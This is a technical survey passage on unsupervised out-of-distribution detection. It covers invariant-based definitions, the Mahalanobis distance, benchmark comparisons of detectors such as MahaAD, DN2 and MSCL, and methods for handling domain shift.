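When the normal data has several classes and no labels, it is unclear whether an input from a new class should count as OOD. In *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021) proposed that an input is OOD if it breaks a property that is constant across the training set. If every training image shows a cat, a dog is OOD. If the images show cats, cars and ships, the class is not constant, so a dog is not OOD.

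Doorenbos and colleagues trained three detectors on one CIFAR-10 class and added further classes one at a time. All three became worse at detecting unseen classes. Only MahaAD continued to detect very different images, such as house numbers. Doorenbos and colleagues consider MahaAD's behaviour correct, while other researchers count the missed classes as errors.

### Properties that stay constant

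Doorenbos and colleagues call a property that is constant across the training data an invariant. An invariant is a function g of an input's feature vector f, where g(f) equals 0 for every training input but not for every possible input. A new input is OOD if g(f) is nonzero for at least one invariant.

The paper illustrates the rule with simple shapes, described by features such as number of sides, orientation and colour. If all the training images show white pentagons pointing the same way, a pentagon at another angle is OOD. But if the training images show various shapes, a pentagon is normal, because the number of sides already varies.

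A common alternative is to call an input OOD if it lies where training data is sparse. Doorenbos and colleagues object that data may be sparse in a region only because what it shows is rare. In a collection of dog photographs, the Norwegian Lundehund, a rare breed, would lie in a sparse region and the German Shepherd in a dense one, although both are dogs.

The rule depends on the list of features, since a property that no feature records cannot be an invariant. Doorenbos and colleagues accept this. They consider OOD detection without labels too broad to be meaningful without some context, and they use general-purpose features to provide that context.

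### From invariants to the Mahalanobis distance

Real data is noisy, so few useful functions are exactly 0 on all of it. Doorenbos and colleagues therefore look for functions with a small average squared value over the n training inputs:

e = (1/n) Σ g(fᵢ)²

Dividing g by 1,000 would make e smaller without making the property any more constant. To prevent this, they require the gradient of g to have length 1 at every training input. The gradients of different invariants must also be at right angles, so that no invariant repeats another. The anomaly score compares each invariant's value for the new input with its typical value in training:

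s(f) = Σₖ gₖ(f)² / eₖ

The problem has an exact solution if the invariants are linear, meaning g(f) = a·f + b, where the vector a has length 1.

1. For a given a, setting the derivative of e with respect to b to zero gives b = -a·μ, where μ is the mean of the training features. The invariant is then g(f) = a·(f - μ), and e is the variance of the training data along a. In matrix form, e = aᵀSa, where S is the covariance matrix.
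2. Minimising aᵀSa while keeping a at length 1 gives the condition Sa = λa, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. So a is an eigenvector of S, and e = λ. The best invariant is the direction with the smallest variance.
3. Each further invariant must be at right angles to the earlier ones, so it is the eigenvector with the next smallest eigenvalue.
4. S⁻¹ has the same eigenvectors as S, with eigenvalues 1/λₖ. With one invariant per feature, the score is therefore

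s(f) = Σₖ (aₖ·(f - μ))² / λₖ = (f - μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f - μ)

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the mean, with each direction scaled by how much the training data varies along it.

### Adding the second disc

Suppose that, of the two discs of radius 1, only the right-hand one, centred at (5, 0), is normal at first. The variance is 0.25 in every direction, so the score is 4 times the squared distance from (5, 0). Adding the left-hand disc as a second normal class moves the mean to (0, 0) and raises the variance along the first axis to 25.25. The variance along the second axis stays at 0.25, so the score becomes x₁²/25.25 + x₂²/0.25.

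| Input | Score with one normal disc | Score with both discs |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0), a class centre | 0 | 0.99 |
| (0, 0), a new class in the gap | 100 | 0 |
| (15, 0), a new class further out | 400 | 8.9 |
| (0, 3), above the gap | 136 | 36 |
| (5, 3), above the right-hand disc | 36 | 37 |

With both discs, no normal point scores above 5. The detector still easily rejects inputs 3 units above the horizontal axis, because the second coordinate remains nearly constant. The first coordinate now varies, so the origin gets the most normal score possible.

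If the discs stand for two scanners and the second coordinate reflects disease, this is what the user wants. At the midpoint between the scanners, the detector accepts vertical displacements of only up to 1.1 units, compared with 6 for the ball of classical SVDD. But if the discs stand for two classes, a new class in the gap is no easier to detect than before. For OOD inputs spread over a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the AUROC is about 22%, well below chance. The new class at (15, 0) does stand out, because an extreme enough value raises the anomaly score even for a property that varies within the normal data.

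The Mahalanobis distance also does not fully solve the problem of the rare dog breed. Suppose 95% of the normal points lie in the left-hand disc and 5% in the right-hand one. The mean is then (-4.5, 0) and the variance along the first axis is 5. The centre of the rare class scores 18, which is higher than the score of 16 for the OOD input (-5, 2), one unit outside the common disc. This happens because the variances are averages over the training data, so they still depend on how common each class is.

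### MahaAD, DN2 and MSCL

MahaAD applies the Mahalanobis distance to pre-trained features. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, introduced the method for product inspection, without the interpretation in terms of invariants. It works as follows:

1. Pass the normal images through a network trained on ImageNet, without training it further.
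2. At each of several layers, average the features over all positions in the image, which leaves one vector per layer.
3. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of these vectors for each layer.
4. For a new image, compute the Mahalanobis distance at each layer and add up the results.

When there are fewer images than features, as with the 60 toothbrushes in MVTec AD, the training data has no variance in some directions, so S has no inverse. Rippel and colleagues therefore give every direction some variance by replacing S with (1 - ρ)S + ρvI, where v is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the data.

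Their experiments on MVTec AD, with a separate model for each product, show how much the scaling matters. With the same network's features and the same centre, the plain distance from the mean gave an average AUROC of 75.3%, dividing each feature by its own standard deviation gave 79.5%, and the full Mahalanobis distance gave 94.8%.

Rippel and colleagues also found that the directions in which normal images vary least were the ones that revealed defects. They suggest this may be why detectors trained from scratch on normal data often do poorly, since features that barely vary in the training data are hard to learn from it. Doorenbos and colleagues found the same pattern with CIFAR-10 as normal and SVHN as OOD. The least variable directions, which together held 1% of the variance, gave an AUROC of about 93%, compared with about 77% for the most variable directions, which held 50%.

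The other two detectors in the class-count experiment use nearest neighbours. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen, 2020) introduced DN2, which takes features from the last layer before a pre-trained network's classification step. Its anomaly score is an image's average distance to the two closest training images in this feature space.

*Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection* (Reiss and Hoshen, 2021) introduced MSCL, which first adapts the last part of the pre-trained network to the normal data with a contrastive loss. This loss pulls altered copies of the same image together and pushes different images apart. A standard contrastive loss spreads the normal images over the whole feature space, which makes OOD inputs harder to tell from them. MSCL subtracts the mean of the training features before it compares images. *Pediatric Otoscopy Video Screening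 with Shift Contrastive Anomaly Detection* (2021), which builds on MSCL to screen ear examinations, explains that this subtraction prevents the spreading. A second loss keeps the normal images close to their centre.

### The 73-experiment benchmark

Doorenbos and colleagues argued that researchers usually tested a detector on only one or two tasks, which hid how unreliable the methods were. The 2022 version of their paper compares detectors on 73 experiments in five tasks:

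- **Single classes (30 experiments).** These are one-vs-rest tests on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset.
- **Product defects (15).** Each product in MVTec AD has its own detector.
- **Medical images (7).** The OOD images are corrupted scans in two experiments and scans of diseased patients in five.
- **CIFAR-10 against SVHN (1).** All ten classes of CIFAR-10 are normal.
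- **Image style (20).** Photographs or infographics of 173 classes are normal. Pictures in other styles, such as sketches and paintings, are OOD.

Only the last two tasks, which together include 21 experiments, pool many classes of everyday objects. The table gives AUROC values for detectors that use the same pre-trained ResNet-101. The last row is NL-Invs, a newer method that Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) introduced in *Learning Non-Linear Invariants for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The other rows are 2022 results.

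| Detector | Single classes | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Image style | Product defects | Medical images | Mean of the five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFlow | 75.0% | 6.6% | 61.8% | 95.7% | 68.8% | 61.6% |
| DN2 | 91.2% | 57.4% | 76.0% | 86.2% | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| MSCL | 96.3% | 88.3% | 74.4% | 86.4% | 75.2% | 84.1% |
| MahaAD | 92.4% | 94.3% | 78.6% | 91.3% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| NL-Invs | 93.3% | 97.8% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 77.2% | 87.9% |

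CFlow, which estimates the density of pre-trained features, was the best detector of product defects. But when CIFAR-10 was the normal data and SVHN the outliers, it ranked almost every SVHN house number as more normal than the CIFAR-10 images. DN2 and MahaAD performed about equally well on single classes but were 37 points apart on SVHN.

Results also varied within a task. MSCL's AUROC for quick line drawings of the same classes was 33.8% when the normal data were photographs and 91.9% when they were infographics. In the 2021 version, which ran MSCL on the larger ResNet-152, the order was reversed, with 78.8% for photographs and 50.4% for infographics.

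MahaAD was the most consistent of the 2022 detectors, but the mean of the five tasks exaggerates its lead. That mean gives the single SVHN experiment as much weight as all 30 single-class experiments together, and the SVHN experiment accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between MahaAD and DN2. If every experiment counts equally, MahaAD averages 86.8%, MSCL 86.1% and DN2 84.2%.

The medical average also combines very different scores. In the detailed results of Doorenbos and colleagues, MahaAD scored 99.8% on corrupted chest X-rays. On retinal photographs from patients with diabetic eye disease, it scored 52% for the two mildest stages and 79.9% for the most severe. No other detector did much better on the mild stages.

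### From one class to ten

In the central experiment, Doorenbos and colleagues trained MahaAD, DN2 and MSCL on a growing number of CIFAR-10 classes. They kept the total number of training images constant, so that a detector with more classes did not also have more data. They then tested each detector on two kinds of OOD input:

- **New classes of similar photographs.** These came from a held-out CIFAR-10 class and from CIFAR-100. As the number of normal classes grew, the AUROC fell for all three detectors.
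- **Images that look very different.** These were house numbers from SVHN and handwritten digits from MNIST. The AUROC stayed about the same for MahaAD but fell for DN2 and MSCL.

Both outcomes for MahaAD match the rule. Adding classes to the normal data makes class vary within it, so a new class breaks fewer invariants. But photographs of animals and vehicles still share properties that house numbers and handwritten digits lack.

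Doorenbos and colleagues published these results as curves, without exact values. Separate results in the 2021 version show the size of the change between one normal class and all ten. The following AUROC values are for a ResNet-152:

| Detector | One CIFAR-10 class against the other nine | All ten classes against CIFAR-100 | All ten classes against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN2 | 92.5% | 79.2% | 74.5% |
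| MSCL | 97.5% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
| MahaAD | 93.1% | 76.6% | 96.6% |

These detectors trained on 5,000 images for one class and 50,000 for ten, so the table does not reproduce the experiment exactly, but it has the same pattern. With ten normal classes, all three detectors score similarly on CIFAR-100, and MahaAD does far better than the other two on SVHN.

Keeping the total number of images constant may have put the nearest-neighbour detectors at a disadvantage. With ten classes, each class has only a tenth of the images, so a new normal image tends to lie further from its closest neighbours. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DN2 also did poorly on SVHN when it had all 50,000 images. Another possible reason is that each added class creates new places in the feature space where an input counts as normal. The Mahalanobis distance still gives most weight to the directions in which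 all the classes have similar values.

MahaAD also adds up distances from several layers, while DN2 uses only one. In the 2024 paper, Doorenbos and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour score that combined several layers. It averaged 86.2% over the five tasks, compared with 77.5% for DN2 and 86.5% for MahaAD. Much of MahaAD's advantage in the benchmark may therefore come from using several layers rather than from the Mahalanobis distance. Doorenbos and colleagues did not report how the multi-layer nearest-neighbour score changes as classes are added.

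### Invariants that are not linear

Some constant properties are not linear. If the training points form a ring around the origin, both coordinates vary widely, but the distance from the origin is nearly constant. The Mahalanobis distance cannot capture this, so the empty centre of the ring scores as the most normal place.

NL-Invs finds such properties with a neural network. To rule out hypersphere collapse, it uses only steps that preserve volume. Some steps rotate the feature space. Others, called coupling layers, split the features into two parts and add a function of one part to the other:

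(x_a, x_b) → (x_a + t(x_b), x_b)

The function t is a small neural network. Training pushes some of its outputs towards 0 for all normal inputs, and those outputs become the invariants. The network must also reconstruct each normal input after these outputs are set to exactly 0, which makes training more stable.

Non-linear invariants raised the benchmark mean only from 86.5% to 87.2%, and adding the multi-layer nearest-neighbour score raised it to the 87.9% in the table. The gain from non-linear invariants was much larger on six tabular datasets, where NL-Invs averaged 93.5% and MahaAD 82.9%, although DN2's nearest-neighbour score also reached 91.4% there. Doorenbos and colleagues take the smaller gain on images as a sign that the invariants in pre-trained image features are already close to linear.

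The ranking also depends on the network. With the smaller ResNet-18, the mean was 86.8% for NL-Invs, 85.1% for MSCL and 82.4% for MahaAD, and DN2's AUROC on SVHN was only 19.7%. Doorenbos and colleagues chose the settings for this comparison using one of the benchmark's own OOD datasets, which a user would not have.

They also repeated the class-count experiment with NL-Invs. Like MahaAD, NL-Invs still flagged most of the visually different images as classes were added, while MSCL's performance fell more.

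More flexible functions create a new difficulty, because several of them may fit the training data equally well. On the two discs, the second coordinate x₂ is nearly constant. A coupling layer can also compute x₂ - h(x₁), where h is 0 over both discs and rises smoothly to 3 in the middle of the gap. This function equals x₂ at every normal point, so the normal data gives no reason to prefer either one. With x₂ as the only invariant, the origin scores 0 and (0, 3) scores 36, but using x₂ - h(x₁) instead swaps these scores. The outcome therefore depends on which function the training procedure finds.

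### Should a new class count as OOD?

Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that two common tests are unsuitable for unsupervised OOD detection. One is the leave-one-class-out test on CIFAR-10, and the other treats CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as OOD. In both, the training images already vary in class, so under their rule a new class is not OOD. The 2021 benchmark included CIFAR-100 and two tests on new classes in the same image style, but the 2022 version left out all three.

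Bergman and colleagues defend the leave-one-class-out test, arguing that normal data in practice can consist of many unlabelled types and that a detector should still flag a type it has not seen. DN2's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.5% with one normal class to 71.7% with nine, which they count as a loss of performance. *Multi-Class Anomaly Detection* also treats unseen categories as anomalies when several categories are normal. It reports that one detector trained on all the normal categories did better than several one-class detectors used together.

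The invariant rule gives a reason for calling an input OOD, and it correctly predicted that adding classes would affect new classes and house numbers differently. But its conclusion that a new class is not OOD depends on which functions are allowed as invariants. On the two discs, |x₁| - 5 is also nearly constant. Its average squared value is 0.25, the same as for x₂, and it meets the conditions on the gradients. With |x₁| - 5 and x₂ as the two invariants, the origin scores 25/0.25 = 100, as it did when only one disc was normal. Similarly, every member of a collection of cats and cars has the property "cat or car", and a ship does not. The general definition therefore allows new classes to be flagged, although the linear version often fails to flag them.

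The features matter as much as the functions. The detector SSD also uses the Mahalanobis distance, but learns its features from the unlabelled normal images with a contrastive loss. It reached 90.6% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, compared with 76.6% for MahaAD. Unlabelled images can thus contain enough information to detect most new classes. Clustering methods, described later, try to recover the classes themselves.

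The opposite position, that a detector should always flag a new class, also has a problem, because it assumes that the data divides into classes in one obvious way. Each of the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100 contains five narrower ones, so the benchmark's "single class" experiments on this dataset already pool several kinds of object. MahaAD still averaged 92.3% on them. CIFAR-100 also has two broad classes of vehicle, while CIFAR-10 includes cars and trucks. Whether an unfamiliar vehicle belongs to a new class or an existing one depends on how finely the user divides the data, and the training images have no labels to settle the question.

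In many cases, the detector's purpose determines whether a new class should count as out-of-distribution. If the detector protects a classifier trained on nine kinds of object, it should flag a tenth kind, because the classifier would give it a wrong label. If the detector checks whether a camera is working, it should not flag a new kind of object in a sharp, well-lit picture.

The best choice of detector can also depend on the kind of OOD images it needs to detect. In the 2021 experiments with photographs of 173 classes as normal data, DN2 and MahaAD used the same ResNet-152. When the OOD images were photographs of other classes, DN2 reached 72.6% and MahaAD 57.9%. When they were line drawings of the same 173 classes, DN2 reached only 43.8% and MahaAD 74.1%. With infographics as normal data, neither could detect new classes in the same style (53.5% for DN2 and 51.7% for MahaAD).

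## Normal data from several domains

A detector trained on pooled data from several domains, such as different scanners, cameras or factories, can miss anomalies that are small compared with the differences between domains. It may also flag normal inputs from a domain absent from training. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) treats anomalies and changes in the environment as two kinds of shift away from the normal training data.

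### An illustration with two scanners

In this invented example, each image has two features, u and s. Feature u is centred at -5 for one scanner and at 5 for the other. Feature s is centred at 0 in healthy images. Both features have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Diseased images have s = 3 and otherwise resemble healthy images from the same scanner. The anomaly score is the squared distance from the centre of the training data.

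With only the right-hand scanner, the centre is (5, 0). A healthy image scores a² + b², where a and b are its noise in u and s. This sum exceeds any value t with probability exp(-t/2). A diseased image scores a² + 9, so the probability that a random healthy image scores higher is

e^(-4.5) × (the average of e^(-a²/2)) = 0.0111 × 0.707 = 0.008

and the AUROC is 99.2%.

Pooling both scanners moves the centre to (0, 0), and the score becomes u² + s². For the right-hand scanner, u² = (5 + a)² = 25 + 10a + a². Noise of one unit in u now changes the score by about 10, while disease raises the average score by only 8, because s² rises from an average of 1 to 9. The variance of u² is 102, and that of s² in healthy images is 2. The difference between the scores of a random diseased image and a random healthy one therefore has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of √(102 + 102 + 2) = 14.4. If this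 difference is roughly normally distributed, it is positive 71% of the time, so the AUROC is 71%. When the threshold accepts 95% of healthy images, the pooled detector misses about 85% of the diseased ones, while the single-scanner detector misses none.

Either of two changes to the score restores the lost performance. The first is to use the Mahalanobis distance from the previous section, which divides u² by the pooled variance of u, 26, so the noise in u has little effect on the score. The second is to use one centre per scanner and measure the distance to the nearer one. The table also shows the results of each score on healthy images from a new scanner when the threshold accepts 95% of healthy images from the familiar scanners.

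| Score | AUROC for disease, familiar scanners | Healthy images, new scanner at u = 0 | Healthy images, new scanner at u = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from one centre | 71% | Accepted | Flagged |
| Distance scaled by variance | 99.7% | Nearly all accepted | Flagged |
| Distance from the nearer of two centres | 99.2% | Nearly all flagged | Flagged |

Distance from the single centre does not flag images from the new scanner at u = 0, even when they show disease. Diseased images from this scanner score about 10, while healthy images from the familiar scanners score about 27. The scaled distance accepts the new scanner's healthy images and still flags its diseased ones.

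The scaled distance works here because the scanner and the disease affect different features. Suppose another disease shifts images from the right-hand scanner to u = 2 and leaves s unchanged. The scaled distance gives little weight to variation in u, and its AUROC for this disease is only about 24%. Using two centres gives 99.2%, but the user then needs to know which scanner took each training image or find the groups by clustering.

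### Training on one domain and testing on another

If the detector trains only on images from the right-hand scanner, healthy images from the left-hand scanner score about 102. The threshold is about 6, so the detector flags them all. It also becomes worse at separating healthy from diseased images from the left-hand scanner. The detector's centre is 10 units away from these images, so one unit of noise in u changes the score by about 20, and the AUROC falls to about 61%.

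Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, measured such losses on real images. They trained detectors on one domain and calculated the AUROC on that domain and on others. In one test, the normal class was a single handwritten digit from MNIST, and the new domain was MNIST-M, which overlays the same digits with random coloured patches. In another, they used PACS, which has seven classes in four styles. They trained detectors on photographs of one class, and the detectors had to recognise that class in paintings, cartoons and sketches.

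| Detector | MNIST | MNIST-M | Photographs | Art | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 97.7% | 49.9% | 40.9% | 53.4% | 41.2% | 39.5% |
| RD4AD | 98.9% | 58.1% | 81.5% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 55.1% |
| GNL | 96.9% | 70.9% | 87.7% | 65.6% | 68.0% | 62.4% |

RD4AD compresses the features of a pre-trained network, learns to reconstruct them, and uses the reconstruction error as the score. Like Deep SVDD, it was excellent on ordinary digits but close to chance on the coloured ones. These figures may understate the problem in practice because, as with the pooled inspection models, a separate AUROC for each domain does not show whether one threshold works for all of them.

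GNL is the repair that Cao, Zhu and Pang propose. It extends RD4AD in two ways:

- During training, it alters the colours and other surface properties of normal images and penalises the network if the features of the altered copies differ from those of the original. Cao, Zhu and Pang left out shearing and shifting, because these might turn a normal image into an anomalous one.
- At test time, it makes the new image's features more like the training data. It sorts the feature values of the test image and of a random normal training image, then moves each test value part of the way towards the training value of the same rank.

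GNL helped most on MNIST-M, but its scores on new domains remained far below those on the training domain. Its success also depends on whether the artificial alterations resemble the real change. On MVTec AD with artificial changes in brightness, contrast, blur or noise, GNL scored between 94.1% and 97.8%, compared with 98.0% on the original images. RD4AD also did well on these altered images, scoring between 90.1% and 98.9%. With a more severe change in contrast, GNL still reached about 90%, while the competing methods lost 30 to 35 points.

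Changing the domain is particularly damaging when the normal data also contains several classes. Cao, Zhu and Pang ran a version of the digit test with even digits as normal and odd digits as anomalies. RD4AD scored 88.7% on MNIST but 51.7% on MNIST-M, where even GNL reached only 58.5%.

Because these detectors were trained on one domain at a time, the experiments mainly test new domains and provide little evidence about pooling. One result does suggest a pooling effect, since GNL scored 6.2 points higher than RD4AD on photographs, the domain both were trained on. Cao, Zhu and Pang's explanation is that the photographs contain several sub-domains and that RD4AD can fit one of them too closely, but they did not test this by separating the sub-domains.

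*Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which a detector is trained on several domains and tested on a new one. In its PACS example, the training images are photographs, paintings and cartoons of dogs and elephants. The test images are sketches, and the detector should accept dogs and elephants but flag houses and people. The paper's method, SODIUM, learns to separate an image's content from its style and generates copies with the same content in new styles. It then trains a classifier to give the copies similar features. SODIUM needs class labels for the training images, so it is not a one-class method.

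Domains can also change gradually. *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark built from ten years of network traffic, in which normal traffic changes over the years. Training methods that accounted for this change improved performance by up to 3% on average.

### Engine blades under new imaging conditions

Artificial changes may not represent the conditions in a factory. AeBAD-S, a dataset of aircraft engine blades, contains real changes instead. Its 521 normal training images come from one set of conditions, while its 1,639 test images come either from the same conditions or from new backgrounds, lighting or camera angles.

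Detectors that do well on MVTec AD can do much worse on these blades. *NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 68.5% for PatchCore, which compares image patches with stored normal ones, and 80.3% for Dinomaly, although both exceed 99% on MVTec AD. *Filter or Compensate* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced FiCo, which was designed for artificial changes and builds on the same kind of network as RD4AD. FiCo compensates for domain-specific information, so that the pre-trained network and the network that reconstructs its features match more closely, and it filters out abnormal information. On the blades, it reached only 75.7%, below RD4AD's 81.1%.

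The new method, NFAD, reached 91.0%. It treats changes in imaging as directions in feature space and removes those directions before it calculates the score:

1. Train a network on normal images to reconstruct the features of DINOv3, a large pre-trained vision model. The residual r is the difference between the actual and the reconstructed features.
2. Change the lighting or the background of normal images artificially and record how their features move.
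3. Take the 16 directions of greatest movement for each of the two kinds of change. Together they form a matrix V with 32 perpendicular directions, out of 768 in the feature space.
4. For a new image, remove the part of the residual that lies along these directions:

r' = r - VVᵀr

This resembles reducing the weight of u in the scanner example, except that NFAD removes the directions entirely. But on real images, defects do not lie in directions separate from the removed ones. On the blades, the 32 removed directions contained 42.0% of the squared length of the residual at defective patches and 42.1% at normal patches. 32 random directions would contain 4.2%.

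Removing the directions therefore also removes evidence of defects. The detector still works because normal and defective residuals shrink by similar proportions: the ratio of their typical sizes changed by less than 5%. The method also removed a larger share of the normal residuals under new backgrounds and lighting than under familiar conditions. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues conclude that direction alone cannot separate defects from changes in imaging. To locate a defect, NFAD also uses how far the difference extends across the image, since a change in lighting usually affects the whole image and a defect only a small part.

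Filtering accounts for only part of NFAD's lead. Without filtering, the same network scored 86.7%, compared with 84.6% for MMR, the best earlier method in the comparison. Filtering added 4.3 points on the blades and 0.7 on each of two standard inspection datasets.

The blades are difficult even when conditions do not change. NFAD scored 90.6% under familiar conditions, 95.6% with new backgrounds, 91.7% with new lighting and 86.0% with new camera angles, which its artificial changes did not imitate. The comparison includes only averages for the other detectors, so it does not show how many of their errors came from the new conditions and how many from the blades themselves.

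### When a new domain should count as OOD

All these fixes make a detector less sensitive to the domain. But a detector that screens inputs to a colon tissue classifier should flag images from other domains, such as chest X-rays or street scenes.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) found in *Domain Feature Collapse* that detectors often fail at this when a classifier has learned from a single domain. They trained classifiers on 11 labelled datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images and food photographs, and left out about a third of the classes in each. They then tested the detectors on OOD images from the missing classes and from other domains, such as digits, textures and chest X-rays.

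The results below use the reverse of the earlier definition of FPR95. The threshold is set to flag 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, so lower is still better.

A detector based on the highest class probability of a ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue had an average reversed FPR95 of 53.0% over eight datasets from other domains. The paper's abstract gives this figure for MNIST digits, but the rate on the digits alone was 38.2%, which is still high for images that look nothing like tissue.

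Yang and colleagues call the proposed cause "domain feature collapse". All of a tissue classifier's training images came from a microscope, so that fact does not help it classify them. Yang and colleagues claim to prove that supervised training on one domain inevitably discards such information about the domain.

### What the proof establishes

The proof divides an input x into domain features x_d and class features x_y, which are independent of each other. Training produces a representation z, and y is the class label. The mutual information I(a; b) measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The proof assumes that training minimises

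I(x; z) - β I(z; y)

where β is a constant. The first term rewards compression, and the second rewards information about the class. The argument has four steps:

1. Consider only representations that keep everything x reveals about the class. They all have the same I(z; y), so only I(x; z) distinguishes them.
2. Since z is a fixed function of x, I(x; z) equals the entropy of z, which measures how much z varies.
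3. The lowest possible entropy is the amount needed to encode the class. A representation based only on x_y can reach it.
4. A representation that also depends on x_d either has more entropy or loses information about the class. The best representation therefore has I(x_d; z) = 0.

The proof assumes that the quantities it considers have non-zero entropy, meaning that they vary. This conflicts with the setting, because the domain label never varies in single-domain training data, and the features that determine it may be constant too.

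The loss does not force the network to discard a feature that would reveal a new domain. A feature that is constant over the training data adds no entropy, so a network that outputs the class together with a constant signal for "microscope image" has exactly the same loss as one that outputs only the class. In both, I(x_d; z) is 0 over the training data, because x_d does not vary there. But the first network's signal can change when the input is a street scene.

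The argument is more convincing for pooled domains. If tissue images come from two scanners and the scanner is unrelated to the tissue type, encoding the scanner adds entropy. Full compression would remove the scanner information, which is what the user wants for tissue classification.

The proof also does not cover one-class training. With a single class, the label y is constant as well, so the most compressed representation would be the same for every input, which is the hypersphere collapse described earlier for Deep SVDD.

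*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation, which avoids the problem with constant features. In a linear classifier with weight decay, any weight on a direction unrelated to the class increases the penalty without reducing classification errors, so the best solution ignores that direction. A shift along it then leaves the features unchanged. This suggests why the network would drop even a constant feature, although the exact result holds only for the linear model.

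### How much domain information remains

Poor detection does not prove that the information is missing, because the score may not use it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not measure the mutual information directly. Their results depend heavily on the score. With the same ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue, the reversed FPR95 on other domains was 70.7% for a score based on the classifier's outputs, 13.2% for a nearest-neighbour score and 12.5% for the Mahalanobis distance.

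The 2026 paper contains a clearer counterexample to the claim that label-based training on one domain "inevitably" removes the information needed to recognise others. With the Mahalanobis distance, a DINOv2 network fine-tuned with labels on colon tissue had a reversed FPR95 of 0.06% on other domains. On kidney tissue, the figure was 0.16%.

The information that distinguishes domains often seems to remain in directions along which the features vary little. In the 2026 experiments with ResNet-50, the features of six of the eight datasets varied mainly in about as many directions as there were classes, but images from other domains usually differed from normal ones outside these main directions. The Mahalanobis distance gives the directions with little variation more weight than ordinary distance does, which may explain its advantage.

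The number of varying directions does not predict failure well either. Yang and colleagues describe the collapse as severe for colon tissue and mild for photographs of rocks. But in the 2025 results, the Mahalanobis distance with ResNet-50 had a reversed FPR95 of 44.2% for rocks, far worse than the 12.5% for colon tissue. This is partly because the rock photographs are varied and include unusual images, such as one of a marble countertop.

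### Frozen features and new classes

DINOv2 learned from a large, varied set of images. If its weights stay frozen, training on one domain cannot remove what it learned. *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports that such features give nearly perfect results on other domains but very poor results on missing classes from the same domain.

| Detector on frozen DINOv2 features | Other domains, colon | Missing classes, colon | Other domains, average | Missing classes, average |
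|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance (2026) | 0.35% | 100% | 1.09% | 81.2% |
| Nearest neighbours (2025) | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.9% | 79.7% |

The averages cover eight datasets in the 2026 paper and ten in the 2025 paper.

As Yang and colleagues describe it, the Mahalanobis detector computes a separate distance for each class, so it needs class labels and is not a one-class detector in the sense used here. It is also somewhat unclear which features it scored. According to the method section, it used the frozen DINOv2 features, but the researchers explain the 100% result in terms of features from which they had removed the differences between classes. A detector would naturally have trouble with a new class without those differences.

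The nearest-neighbour detector is better evidence about one-class detection because it does not use the labels. Its result of 67.4% on missing colon classes shows that the 100% is not a limit set by the features. It still did much better on other domains than on missing classes, with average AUROCs of 99.6% and 65.1% respectively. Training with labels helped with the missing colon classes, where a nearest-neighbour score on the ResNet-50 features reached a reversed FPR95 of 40.0%.

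### Combining both kinds of features

The 2025 paper therefore uses two detectors in sequence. The first measures nearest-neighbour distance in frozen DINOv2 features, with a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. The second checks the remaining images using features from the trained classifier. With nearest neighbours in both stages and ResNet-50 as the classifier, the average reversed FPR95 on other domains fell from 25.8% to 2.5%. For missing classes, it barely changed, from 64.4% to 64.3%.

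The first stage's performance depends on its threshold. Unusual rock photographs raised the threshold so much that the reversed FPR95 for this dataset remained at 52.5%. Accepting 98% of the training images instead of 99% lowered the reversed FPR95 to 27.9%. The first stage also assumes that normal inputs never come from a new domain, which would be a problem for a user who wants to accept images from new scanners.

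The 2026 paper tries to put both kinds of information into one network. Its method, teacher-guided training, uses the frozen DINOv2 network as a teacher:

1. Compute the teacher's average features for each class.
2. Remove from each image's teacher features the directions in which these averages differ. What remains describes variation within the classes, including style and imaging conditions.
3. Train a classifier to predict both the class and these remaining features.
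4. Discard the teacher after training and apply an ordinary OOD score to the classifier's features.

With ResNet-50 and the Mahalanobis distance, teacher-guided training lowered the average reversed FPR95 from 25.6% to 13.9% on other domains and from 70.1% to 59.1% on missing classes. When the classifier was itself a DINOv2 network, the rate on other domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the teacher added little because the network started from similar features.

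For recognising other domains alone, the frozen teacher was much better than the trained classifier (1.09% against 13.9%). But teacher-guided training lets one network classify images and detect both kinds of OOD input, without running the teacher on each new image. This training needs class labels in steps 1 and 3, so it does not solve the unsupervised problem. Even with those labels, flagging 95% of the images from missing classes meant wrongly flagging more than half of the normal ones.

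## When training ignores the features that define novelty

A network trained without class labels learns the features its training task requires, which may not include the ones that distinguish a new class. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) calls this problem label blindness and argues that it guarantees failure under certain assumptions. In its tests on unseen facial expressions and car models, most such networks did little better than guessing. The assumptions are strong and the proof has a gap, but the experiments show that good results on ordinary benchmarks do not rule out this failure.

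### Mutual information and the information bottleneck

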